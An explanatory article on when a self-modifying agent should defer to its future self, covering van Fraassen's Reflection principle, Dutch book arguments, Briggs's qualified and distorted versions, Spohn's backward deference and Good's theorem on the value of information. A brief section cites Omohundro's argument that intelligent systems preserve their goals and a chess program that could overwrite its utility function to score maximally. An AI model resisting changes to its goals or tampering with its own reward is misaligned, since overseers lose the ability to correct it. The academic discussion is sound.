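# When a self-modifying agent should defer to the successor it expects to become

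## What a self-modifying agent has to decide

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options based on its beliefs and aims: a person, a firm, a computer program. The textbook agent keeps the same aims and way of reasoning from one choice to the next, but real agents often change. People learn, forget, convert and fall in love, and a program with write access to its own code could alter itself far more thoroughly. Such an agent sometimes knows, while it is choosing, that a later version of itself will wish it had chosen otherwise. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how an agent should use this knowledge, at first considering human believers and gamblers and later machines that rewrite themselves.

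An agent must decide today where to sink a well, because the drilling crew leaves tonight. Option A is the northern plot, which may have more water than the southern plot or none at all. Option B is the southern plot, which certainly has some. The agent prefers A but expects that tomorrow it will wish it had chosen B. The *present agent* is the agent as it is today. Its *successor* is the later version of the same agent, after it has learned something or undergone a *modification*, meaning any foreseen change to its way of forming beliefs, its memory, its utilities or its rule for choosing.

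### Credence, utility and regret

A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) lists three axioms that an agent's credences at any one time should obey. No credence is negative, a claim that has to be true gets credence 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Suppose the present agent has credence 0.6 in X, the claim that there is water under the northern plot.

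A *utility* is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. In this example, a working northern well has utility 10, a dry hole 0 and the southern well 5. An option's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. For A that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and for B it is 5. The present agent therefore prefers A by a margin of 1.

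A geologist's report on the northern plot is due tomorrow, after the crew has gone. The agent thinks the report will be favourable with probability 0.6 if there is water and 0.1 if there is none. Its credence that the report will be favourable is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Under *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns some evidence and nothing more moves to the credences it already had conditional on that evidence. The agent's conditional credence in X given a favourable report is its credence in both divided by its credence in a favourable report, 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. For an unfavourable report it is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4.

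*Regret* here is the amount by which the successor judges the rejected option's expected utility to exceed that of the chosen one. In this literature, it need not involve a painful feeling. After an unfavourable report, the successor values A at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and B still at 5, so its regret at having chosen A is 1. After a favourable report, it values A at 9 and has no regret.

The present agent has credence 0.6 that the report will be unfavourable, so it thinks it will probably regret choosing A. A still has the higher expected utility today, because it would fall short of the alternative by only 1 after an unfavourable report but exceed it by 4 after a favourable one. A's overall advantage in expected utility is therefore 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

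### Four ways to end up wishing for B

The successor may form its wish because it received an unfavourable report, in which case it has learned something the present agent did not know. It may also form the wish for other reasons.

Suppose instead that no report arrives, and a fever overnight leaves the agent gloomy about everything, including water. Its credence in X drops to 0.4 without any evidence. Or suppose the agent forgets the old map that was its reason for 0.6. In either case, the successor's judgement or memory has been damaged.

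A different successor has sound judgement and the same credence of 0.6, but its utilities have changed. Perhaps it now cares about a neighbour who could share the southern well, and values that well at 8.

In the last possibility, the successor keeps the agent's credences and utilities but uses a different *decision rule*, the procedure that takes an agent from what it believes and wants to what it does. Suppose it now picks the option with the better worst case instead of maximizing expected utility. The worst that A can bring is 0 and the worst that B can bring is 5, so it wishes for B.

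| What happened overnight | Credence in X | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Regret at having chosen A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (present agent) | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Unfavourable report | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fever or forgetting | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| New concern for the neighbour | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Switch to the worst-case rule | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | none on this measure |

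The rows for the report and the fever are identical, so a present agent that knew only how large its regret would be could not tell which of the two was coming. But only the report is evidence about whether there is water, because an unfavourable report is more than twice as likely over dry ground as over water (0.9 against 0.4), while the fever is equally likely either way.

The other two rows are odd in their own ways. The 2 in the neighbour's row is on the successor's scale of utility, and nothing in the definition makes it comparable with a 2 on the present agent's scale. The worst-case successor wishes for B although it would calculate the same 6 and 5 as before, so a measure built on expected utility does not register its complaint at all. (The measure does work for a switch between evidential and causal decision theory, the two rules that philosophers most often set against each other,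 because both maximize expected utility and differ in how they calculate it.)

How the present agent should respond to the coming regret depends on which of these stories is true. With the report or the fever, the agent and its successor disagree about the ground under the northern plot, so the agent has to decide whose opinion is more reliable. With the neighbour, they could agree on every fact about both plots and still disagree about where the well should go. With the worst-case rule, they disagree about where it should go even though they also agree on what each outcome is worth. No single test fits all these disagreements, so the agent first has to find out which change is coming. One event may bring several changes. For example, four years at a university will usually alter what a student knows, how she weighs evidence and what she wants.

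### The Reflection principle

Where the disagreement is about the facts, the best-known candidate for a test is a principle that Bas van Fraassen put forward in "Belief and the Will" (1984) and named *Reflection*:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = x) = x

P_now is the present agent's credence, P_later is the successor's, and the upright bar means "given that". Reflection requires that one's present credence in X, given that one's later credence in X will be x, be x. For example, the present agent satisfies Reflection about the well if its credence in water, given that its credence in water tomorrow will be 0.4, is 0.4. Briggs describes such an agent as treating its future self as an expert.

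Usually the present agent does not know what its later credence will be. For that situation there is a weaker form of the principle: *present credence equals expected later credence*. It follows from Reflection in two steps. By the law of total probability, the present credence in X is an average of conditional credences, one for each value that the later credence might take:

P_now(X) = P_now(X | P_later(X) = 0.9) × P_now(P_later(X) = 0.9) + P_now(X | P_later(X) = 0.4) × P_now(P_later(X) = 0.4)

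By Reflection, we can then replace the two conditional credences with 0.9 and 0.4. With credence 0.4 in a favourable report and 0.6 in an unfavourable one, the sum is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, which is the agent's present credence.

The weaker form does not imply Reflection. Suppose a malfunction unrelated to water will set the successor's credence in water to 0.9 with probability 0.4 and to 0.4 with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.6, so the weaker form holds. But given that the malfunction produces 0.9, the present agent's credence in water should stay at 0.6, so Reflection fails. An agent's credence can therefore equal its successor's expected credence even when the agent has no reason to trust the successor.

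The weaker form needs no separate defence for an agent that learns by conditionalization, because it restates the law of total probability, as Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. On their reading, contemplating what one might observe adds no information and so should not change any credence. In one of their examples, an analyst weighs two hypotheses about a repeated trial, that the chance of success is exactly one half and that it could be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes, the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to about 0.84. A sixth success, with probability about 0.80, would raise it to about 0.90, and a failure, with probability about 0.20, would cut it to about 0.60. The analyst can be fairly sure that the next trial will strengthen the hypothesis, but the expected credence is still 0.84 because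 the small rise is likely and the large fall is unlikely. The well case had the same structure, with a probable small regret set against an improbable large gain.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, later stated a version that doesn't need precise numbers. It requires a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions they think they may later have about it. His example is a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, although under his own manual every possible set of overnight data will bring the figure below 20 per cent by eight the next morning. Something is wrong with the forecaster's procedures, and we can tell without waiting to see whether it rains. The well case passes this test, since 0.6 lies between 0.4 and 0.9. It would fail if both possible reports lowered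 the credence, for example to 0.4 and 0.5.

Reflection has two limits. First, it relates credences to one another but doesn't supply any of them. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) describes it as a constraint on an agent's present beliefs about its future probabilities that doesn't specify what an agent who violates it should revise. Second, the formula doesn't include how the later credence comes about, so, read literally, it applies to the fever case as well as the geologist case. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. Most of the proposed counterexamples involve less favourable changes, such as those caused by drugs or memory loss.

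### Beliefs, preferences and choices

To *defer* to a successor is to adopt a belief, preference or choice because it is the successor's.

A present agent that defers only to its successor's beliefs keeps its own utilities. If it knew today that the report would be unfavourable, it would lower its credence to 0.4, calculate values of 4 for A and 5 for B, and sink the southern well. Deferring to the beliefs of the successor that cares about the neighbour would change nothing, because that successor's credence is also 0.6. The present agent would choose B in that case only if it adopted the successor's preferences and valued the southern well at 8 today. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) proposes Desire Reflection, a principle for preferences that parallels Reflection.

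Deferring to a successor's choice means leaving the decision to the successor, for instance by paying the crew to stay another day. The present agent can do this without knowing what the successor will believe or want, but it can't adopt the successor's credence or utility without some idea of what that credence or utility is. Ulysses does the reverse of deferring when he has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens. He foresees what he will want when he hears them and prevents his later self from making the decision.

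An agent can predict what its successor will do without deferring to the successor's preferences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates two questions about such an agent: which utility function it uses to score the future, and which policy it expects to be acting then. (A policy is a function from the history so far to the next action.) The paper's example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. What the paper calls a hedonistic agent defers to its successor's preferences. It scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it gives the replacement a perfect score. A realistic agent predicts that its successor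 would play bad chess, because any move would satisfy it, and scores that prospect by its current utility function.

### Where the question comes from

Van Fraassen's original case for Reflection was a Dutch book argument, which shows that an agent with certain credences will accept a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss. In 1995 he illustrated how this works with a boy called Pierino, who trades toys. Today Pierino values one block as highly as three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble as highly as three blocks. He trades three marbles for one block now, and a year later he trades nine blocks for three marbles. Each trade is fair by his values at the time, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. The change in his utilities is enough to cause the loss, without any deception or factual error. A change in credences can have the same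 effect, because the fair price of a bet depends on how likely one thinks the event is. But by 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to base Reflection on betting, which he thought might depend on too simple a model of decision, and he used the weather forecaster instead.

Everitt and colleagues trace the work on self-modifying machines to two proposals. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007) may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes this idea with an agent that scores each possible rewrite by its current utility function and modifies itself only if the score strictly rises.

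Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, the present self defers to its later self, while in models of self-rewriting the present self judges every successor it might create. The two approaches conflict less than this contrast suggests, because Reflection is about credences and the models are mostly about utilities and policies. They do conflict when a single modification changes both the agent's credences and its utilities or policies.

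Both traditions also assume that the successor is the same agent. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) questions that assumption for systems that can edit their own evaluators and self-models, because such a system would be altering the machinery it would use to recognise a later state as a continuation of itself.

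## When the successor's beliefs should be adopted now

Van Fraassen defended Reflection in 1984 by arguing that an agent who violates it will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is sure to cost it money. Briggs uses variables for the credences in this argument, and numbers from the well example can replace them.

### The bets

Suppose the agent's credence that there is water under the northern plot is 0.6, and there is an even chance of a fever overnight that would lower that credence to 0.4. No report is due, and nothing else could bring the credence to 0.4. The agent regards the fever as irrelevant to whether there is water. So its credence in water, given that its later credence will be 0.4, is still 0.6, but Reflection requires it to be 0.4.

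The agent's credences determine which prices it considers fair. If its credence in water is 0.6, it considers $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is water, and it will buy or sell at that price. A bookmaker who knows the agent's credences, but nothing about the ground, now offers three bets.

1. Today the bookmaker sells the agent a $100 ticket on water for $60, on the understanding that the sale is void unless the agent's credence falls to 0.4. The price is fair because the agent's credence in water, given such a fall, is 0.6.
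2. Today the bookmaker also offers an even bet of $10 that the credence will fall to 0.4. The agent wins $10 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't.
3. Tomorrow, if the credence has fallen to 0.4, the bookmaker buys a $100 ticket on water from the successor for $40, which the successor considers fair.

| | Ticket bought for $60 | Bet on the fall | Ticket sold for $40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
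| No fever | 0 | −$10 | no sale | −$10 |
| Fever, water | +$40 | +$10 | −$60 | −$10 |
| Fever, dry ground | −$60 | +$10 | +$40 | −$10 |

If the fever comes, the agent will have bought a ticket for $60 and sold an identical one for $40, losing $20. The second bet spreads this loss so that the agent is $10 down with or without a fever. In general, the loss is the stake, times the chance that the agent will come to hold the later credence, times the gap between that credence and the one the agent now has conditional on holding it. Here that is $100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10. An agent that satisfies Reflection has no such gap, so it loses nothing. If the later credence were higher than the conditional one, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet.

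The argument matters beyond Reflection because David Lewis had already used the same construction to defend conditionalization. If we replace "the credence falls to 0.4" with "the agent learns a piece of evidence", the three bets can be used to exploit anyone who would respond to that evidence without conditionalizing. A philosopher who rejects the argument for Reflection therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't defeat the argument for conditionalization.

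### Six counterexamples

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six types, each with a different kind of change between now and later.

The simplest counterexamples to Reflection involve damaged judgement. Christensen (1991) imagines a drug, LSQ, that gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that an agent certain it will take LSQ tonight should be 99 per cent sure today that it can fly. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives a more ordinary example. A sober person is sure that after ten drinks they will be unable to drive safely but will think they can.

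In Talbott's (1991) example of memory loss, someone eating spaghetti tonight will eventually forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti at 10 per cent of their dinners. Their credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1. Reflection requires them to have that credence now, while they are eating the spaghetti.

In Arntzenius's example (2003), the successor's memory is intact but no longer trustworthy. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will, on arrival, replace the traveller's memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain road can see where they are, and nobody will tamper with their memories. Yet on arrival their credence that they came through the mountains will drop from 1 to 1/2, because the monks would have given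 them the same memories if they had come by sea.

In Maher's example, the successor overrates real evidence from a magician, Persi. The agent is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows the outcome of a fair coin toss, but he is so persuasive that, after talking to him, the agent will be certain of whatever outcome he reports. Reflection would require the agent to be certain today that Persi's report will be correct, even though it thinks he may be guessing.

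Bovens (1995) proposed a case in which the agent changes only through ordinary learning and nothing is wrong with the successor. A scientist at a small-town university has apparently strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. Most small-town scientists rightly come to doubt such discoveries within three months, so the scientist expects to end up with a credence of about 0.01. The objection to Reflection is that the scientist expects evidence against the hypothesis but does not yet have it.

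Briggs gives an example of a change in epistemic standards, meaning what an agent counts as a good reason for belief. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who hold that people may choose some of their beliefs. The agnostic expects that studying there would leave them with a credence of 0.9 that God exists, but enrolling is not evidence about whether God exists.

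A defender of Reflection could accept these results, including LSQ, but Maher shows that Reflection can then require an agent to seek out a bet it should expect to lose money on. Suppose a bookmaker will pay $1 for a correct bet on a coin toss and charge $2 for a wrong one. An agent with credence 0.5 in heads should decline. Suppose also that a free, harmless drug would make the agent certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability. By Reflection, the agent should be certain today that whichever outcome the drug makes it believe in will occur. The drug would then be as good as real information about the toss, and an agent that maximizes expected utility would have to take it and bet. But the bet would still have only an even chance of winning, so its expected return would be 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50.

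### Qualified Reflection

Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it to agents that trust their successors in a precisely defined way. *Qualified Reflection* requires that P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r, provided that the agent meets two conditions for every body of evidence E that it might acquire in the meantime:

- (i) P_now(P_later(X | E) = P_now(X | E)) = 1. The agent is certain that its successor will draw the same conclusion about X from E as it would draw today.
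- (ii) P_now(E | P_later(E) = 1) = 1. The agent is certain that if its successor comes to be certain of E, then E is true.

The first condition means that the agent is certain its successor will conditionalize, and the second that it is certain the successor will do so on true evidence. Briggs also makes three idealizing assumptions: the agent knows its own credences, exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence is true, and the agent can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

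The proof doesn't rely on bets. In the geologist example, suppose the favourable report comes in two versions, one that mentions damp clay and one that mentions gravel. Each has a chance of 0.2 and supports a credence of 0.9 in water. Now suppose the agent learns today only that its credence tomorrow will be 0.9. By condition (ii), its successor will really have received one of these reports and not merely dreamt it. By condition (i), the agent's credence today conditional on either report is also 0.9. The agent doesn't know which report it will be, so it averages the two, weighted by their chances: (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.9. In general, every body of evidence that would bring the successor to a credence of r already supports r, so the average over all of them is also r.

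Both conditions concern what the present agent is certain of, not what will happen. An agent that will conditionalize perfectly but suspects it won't is exempt. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that conditionalization implies Reflection. According to Briggs, he confused the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach.

Four of the six examples violate a condition. LSQ violates condition (i) if it makes people overrate their evidence, and condition (ii) if it makes them certain of false evidence that would justify believing they can fly. The forgotten dinner, Shangri-La and the magician violate condition (i).

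Bovens's scientist meets both conditions, and Briggs accepts that Reflection applies. Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 0.9 chance that true evidence, properly weighed, will lower their credence in the hypothesis to 0.01. Even if the credence would otherwise rise to 1, it can be no higher today than 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the scientist already knows the record of other small-town scientists, and that record is evidence against the hypothesis. Briggs allows that there may be practical reasons to be more confident, for instance if a scientific career depends on confidence.

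Whether an applicant to William James University should defer to their future beliefs depends on how they expect its teaching to affect their judgement. They should defer if they expect it to help them notice a kind of evidence they now miss, but keep their present credence if they regard it as harmful. If they expect some of each, they need a credence in between, which Qualified Reflection doesn't determine. The account also doesn't cover an education that would give the applicant good reason to doubt conditionalization itself, since Briggs assumes that conditionalization is right.

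### How far to discount a doubtful successor

Few agents are certain that they will go on conditionalizing, and with the slightest doubt Qualified Reflection no longer applies. For agents with doubts, Briggs offers *Distorted Reflection*:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the successor's expected overconfidence. To calculate it, list the ways in which the successor might arrive at a credence of r, each consisting of some evidence together with that credence. For each way W, subtract the credence that W supports by the present agent's lights from r. Then average the differences, weighting each by how likely it is that the successor arrived at r in that way:

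D_r = Σ [r − P_now(X | W)] × P_now(W) / P_now(P_later(X) = r)

The present agent should adopt a credence below r if the successor is likely to be too sure of X, in which case D_r is positive, and above r if the successor is likely to be too doubtful, in which case D_r is negative.

Distorted Reflection is a theorem of probability, so no coherent agent can violate it. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is also useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into easier parts. The agent still has to estimate those parts itself, and it can't estimate D_r if it has no idea how a modification will affect its judgement.

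The magician shows how the calculation works. If Persi reports heads, the agent thinks it 90 per cent likely that he knows. In the remaining 10 per cent he is guessing, and will be right half the time. The report therefore supports a credence of 0.95 in heads, while the successor will have credence 1. The only way to arrive at 1 is through his report, so D = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the present agent's credence in heads, given that its successor will be certain of heads, should be 0.95. (Maher, who doesn't count lucky guesses, puts it at 0.9.)

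Briggs then changes the story so that Persi speaks faster when he is guessing. The chance of a slow report of heads is 0.45, and a slow report supports certainty. The chance of a fast one is 0.05, and a fast report supports a credence of only 0.5, but the successor will be certain of heads in either case. Now D = [(1 − 0.5) × 0.05 + (1 − 1) × 0.45] / 0.5 = 0.05, as before. The present agent should therefore make the same allowance in both stories, even though the successor is certain to be slightly overconfident in the first, and is probably right but might be badly overconfident in the second.

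D_r can also be close to zero because opposite errors cancel. An agent might expect its successor to weigh evidence badly but have no idea in which direction it will err. It should then adopt roughly its successor's credence, even though it has little confidence in its successor's judgement.

With LSQ, the size of the discount, D, depends on what else could have produced the belief. Suppose first that no possible evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 in being able to fly, and that coming to have that credence has no bearing on whether the agent can fly. Then D is 0.99 minus the agent's present credence. Subtracting D from 0.99 gives the present credence, so the agent should ignore the prediction.

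In Briggs's second version, there is some evidence that would justify the belief. God might come down from the clouds and announce in a booming voice that the agent can fly. Such an announcement would support a credence of 0.99, and any other evidence would leave the credence at 0.001. The chance of a real announcement is 0.001. If the agent takes LSQ, it will be certain that it heard one, whether it did or not. This is a modification that may or may not have corrupted the successor, and from the inside the successor could not tell. Briggs's formula for the expected overconfidence is:

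D = 0.989 × P(drug and no announcement) / [P(drug and no announcement) + P(announcement)]

Here 0.989 is the difference between 0.99 and 0.001, and the fraction is the probability that the successor's belief comes from the drug alone. Briggs doesn't specify the chance of taking the drug. If that chance is 0.1 and independent of the announcement, the fraction is 0.0999 / 0.1009, or about 0.99, so D is about 0.979. The present agent's credence that it can fly, given that its successor will be 99 per cent sure of it, should then be about 0.011. If the chance of taking the drug is only 0.001, the fraction falls to about one half, D falls to about 0.494, and the credence rises to about 0.496.

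| Chance of the drug | Probability that the belief comes from the drug alone | Credence in flying, given that the successor's is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.980 |

In the first row, the drug is certain, so the credence is the one the agent has today. In the second, the drug almost certainly caused the successor's belief, but the belief still makes flying about five times as likely as the agent now thinks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption is enough to halve the weight of the successor's opinion, because real evidence for this belief is just as rare. For a belief that good evidence often produces, such as that it will rain tomorrow, the same chance of corruption would hardly matter. An agent deciding how far to trust a modified successor therefore has to compare the probability that the modification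 would produce the belief without good evidence with the probability that good evidence would produce it.

### What the sure loss shows

A bookmaker can be certain of winning $10 from an agent that expects a fever and keeps its credence of 0.6. This is odd if the agent is right to keep that credence, and philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong.

Maher, who credits the point to Levi, argues that the agent would never make the bets. If it can foresee the fever, it can also foresee that its feverish successor will sell a ticket for $40. Once it counts that sale among the consequences of the first two bets, it expects to lose $10 and declines them. Maher compares the foreseen sale to a tax on gambling winnings, which is a good reason to refuse a bet at odds that would otherwise be fair. Uncertainty about whether the bookmaker will offer the third bet doesn't help the argument either,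 because the loss is then no longer certain, and people often have good reason to risk a loss. Briggs is unconvinced and finds Skyrms's 1993 reply compelling.

Christensen replies that the bets expose a conflict between credences held at different times, which don't have to agree. If two people disagree about the well, a bookmaker can profit by selling one of them a ticket for $60 and buying an identical one from the other for $40. Their joint loss doesn't make either of them irrational, and Christensen thinks the same is true of an agent and its successor. He holds that changing one's mind is no more inconsistent than disagreeing with someone else, and that only beliefs held at the same time need to be coherent. On this view, no rational norms link beliefs at different times, so the Dutch book argument for conditionalization fails along with the one for Reflection. The present agent would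 have no special duty to defer to its successor's opinion, though it could still use that opinion as evidence, as it would a stranger's.

Briggs replies that planning requires more than this. An agent that decides today to drill a second well tomorrow if the report is favourable is counting on its successor to read the report as it would. Inference and planning both require an agent's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. This link can't forbid changes of belief, but it should rule out policies for revising beliefs that would lead to changes the agent now considers senseless. Briggs thinks conditionalization is about as strong as this constraint should be.

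This reply gives an agent a reason to adopt a sound policy for revising its beliefs and to follow that policy when it can, but not to trust a successor that will be unable to follow it. The reply therefore doesn't defend Reflection in the fever or LSQ cases. A follower of Christensen could accept much of it, because having a policy today is a fact about the agent today.

Green and Hitchcock (1994) defend Reflection as a description of a mildly idealized agent they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he corrects the mistake as soon as he notices it, and he expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates. He can therefore accept his expected later credence today. Briggs objects that most of us are not like Joe and would do badly to imitate him, just as people who do wrong would do badly to imitate angels, who never need to apologize.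 The counterexamples also require only that the agent think a mishap is possible, and it is hard to see how admitting one's own fallibility could be irrational.

Briggs's own diagnosis distinguishes incoherence from *self-doubt*. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. A person who believes that they hold two such beliefs must be mistaken, either about what they believe or about the claim itself, but their beliefs are consistent, and they may have good evidence that they are confused.

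Briggs tests which of the two a Dutch book reveals by keeping the agent's actual bets fixed and asking how they would have paid if the world had been different. If the fever never comes, the agent makes only the first two bets and loses $10. Those same bets would have paid $50 if there had been a fever and water under the plot, so they do not lose in every possible world. The loss is certain only because a fever would change the agent's credence and lead it to make the third bet as well.

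By the same test, Briggs argues, the Dutch book for conditionalization does reveal incoherence, because the bets of an agent that violates conditionalization lose in every world the test allows. The contrast with Reflection relies on Lewis's assumption that the agent cannot mistake its evidence, which excludes worlds where the evidence differs from what the agent learned. Given that assumption, an agent that violates Reflection suspects that it will fail to conditionalize. That suspicion may be well founded, and someone who might be forced to take LSQ, for example, ought to have it.

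Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) is more favourable to the original argument. It proposes that Dutch book arguments across time have a sound foundation if we read them undogmatically, and it adds an argument from accuracy. A measure of inaccuracy scores a credence by its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. The accuracy argument derives reflection principles from the aim of minimizing expected inaccuracy, which would tie them to approximating the truth as well as to consistency among credences.

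The well example suggests how accuracy might support Reflection, and when it might not. If distance is measured by its square, then before the geologist's report a credence of 0.6 minimizes both the agent's expected distance from the successor's credence and its expected distance from the truth. Before a possible fever, these two aims conflict. The credence closest on average to the successor's is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, but the agent expects an inaccuracy of 0.25 from a credence of 0.5 and only 0.24 from 0.6. An agent that wants to be accurate should aim at its successor's credence only when it expects that credence to follow the truth.

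### Integrity and disability

Van Fraassen's 1995 paper, which replaces his argument about bets with one about a weather forecaster, defends Reflection without exceptions for bad cases. Ulysses seems to be a counterexample, since he thinks steering for the rocks would be disastrous but expects to think otherwise when he hears the Sirens. Van Fraassen has two answers to cases like this.

The first argument appeals to the agent's integrity. Suppose a scientist who is not a materialist learns that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in philosophical materialism, and that their own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. They should not simply predict that they will become a materialist, as they might predict that their hair will turn grey, because knowing about the deficiency lets them resolve to change their mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people whose chilblains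 hurt before rain learn, as their condition gets worse, to wait for a sharper pain before predicting rain.

Sometimes the effect will be too strong to resist. Van Fraassen's second answer is that the later state is then not really the agent's opinion, any more than what a person says in their sleep is theirs. Reflection therefore doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to a time when the agent expects to be dead.

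He deals with memory loss separately. A year from now, someone who had a croissant for breakfast today should be able to say roughly how often they used to eat croissants, but should have no opinion about today's breakfast. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes today's certainty. This works for a successor that knows what it has forgotten and suspends judgement, but not for Talbott's diner, who will have a definite credence of 0.1.

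Maher had already criticized van Fraassen's 1984 version of the appeal to integrity, which compared violating Reflection to saying that one might break a promise to marry. Maher argues that violating Reflection is more like saying that one would be foolish to make the promise. People can say that without breaking any commitment. The appeal to disability faces borderline cases, as van Fraassen admits. A person who has drunk a bottle or two of wine with dinner and feels confident about driving home still seems to have an opinion. The reclassification also does little to help an agent that is about to be modified. The agent still has to predict whether its successor will be able to weigh evidence properly, and Briggs's two conditions already require that prediction.

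### Deferring backwards

Spohn accepts that Reflection holds only for favourable changes and asks what should govern the others. Taking up an idea of Titelbaum's, he reverses the direction. After an unfavourable change, the later self should defer to the earlier one:

P_later(X | P_now(X) = x) = x

(His own version conditions on all of the agent's earlier credences, not only the credence in X.) If the feverish successor finds a note recording yesterday's credence of 0.6, and knows that it has been ill, it should return to 0.6. It would then no longer wish that it had sunk the southern well. An agent that foresees a harmful modification can therefore leave a record for its successor to defer to, rather than only choosing between deferring to the successor and ignoring it. Spohn sees museums, archives and the invention of writing as applications of the backward-looking principle.

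Spohn combines both directions of deference in a *full reflection principle*: whichever state the agent is in, it should defer to the superior one. The two directions can't both apply to the same change, because each self would then defer to the other, which is possible only if their credences already agree. Spohn leaves it to the agent to judge which state is superior, so the principle doesn't depend on settling whether gut feelings or epiphanies are improvements. This works when both selves agree on which state is superior. But a convert and the sceptic they used to be may each consider their own state superior, and the principle then lets each disregard the other.

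Spohn also claims that every change of belief is either favourable or unfavourable, which he needs for the full principle to cover all single changes. The magician is a difficult case for that claim. After talking to Persi, the agent knows more than before but is overconfident. Returning to its earlier credence of 0.5 would discard what Persi told it, while staying at 1 would ignore the chance that he was guessing. The credence that fits everything it knows is 0.95, which neither its earlier nor its later self has.

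## When to let the successor make the choice

In the well example, the crew leaves tonight and the geologist's report arrives tomorrow. If the agent could keep the crew for another day, its successor could choose the plot after reading the report. This suggests a second test of deference: whether the agent, judging by its present credences and utilities, would rather leave the choice to its successor than make it now.

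### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by waiting for free information before it chooses. The report has a 0.4 probability of being favourable, in which case the successor would choose A, which would then be worth 9. If the report is unfavourable, the successor would choose B, worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, while choosing A today is worth 6. The difference of 0.6 is the regret the agent expects if it chooses A today, since there is a 0.6 probability that A will turn out to be worth 1 less than B. The agent should be willing to pay the crew up to 0.6 to stay.

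Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. If e_1, e_2 and so on are the possible results, and EU is expected utility, then:

- value of choosing now = the maximum, over the options, of Σ P(e_k) × EU(option given e_k)
- value of waiting = Σ P(e_k) × the maximum, over the options, of EU(option given e_k)

The two lines differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. An agent that chooses now has to pick one option for all the results, while its successor can pick the best option for each. The second value can't be smaller, because the successor can always pick the option that the agent would pick now. It is larger if some result would make a different option better.

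Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of Good's result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

### Where the proof can fail

Good's proof assumes that gathering information doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, change the relevant facts or change the available options. Without these assumptions, the theorem is "clearly false", as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Skyrms illustrates several of them with examples. In one, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test showed that the match had been dry, but it also used up the match.

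The agent must also be certain that its successor will conditionalize and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither of them should wait for more information before choosing.

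*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee fails in games where an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is choosing between. Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, for reasons related to Newcomb's problem.

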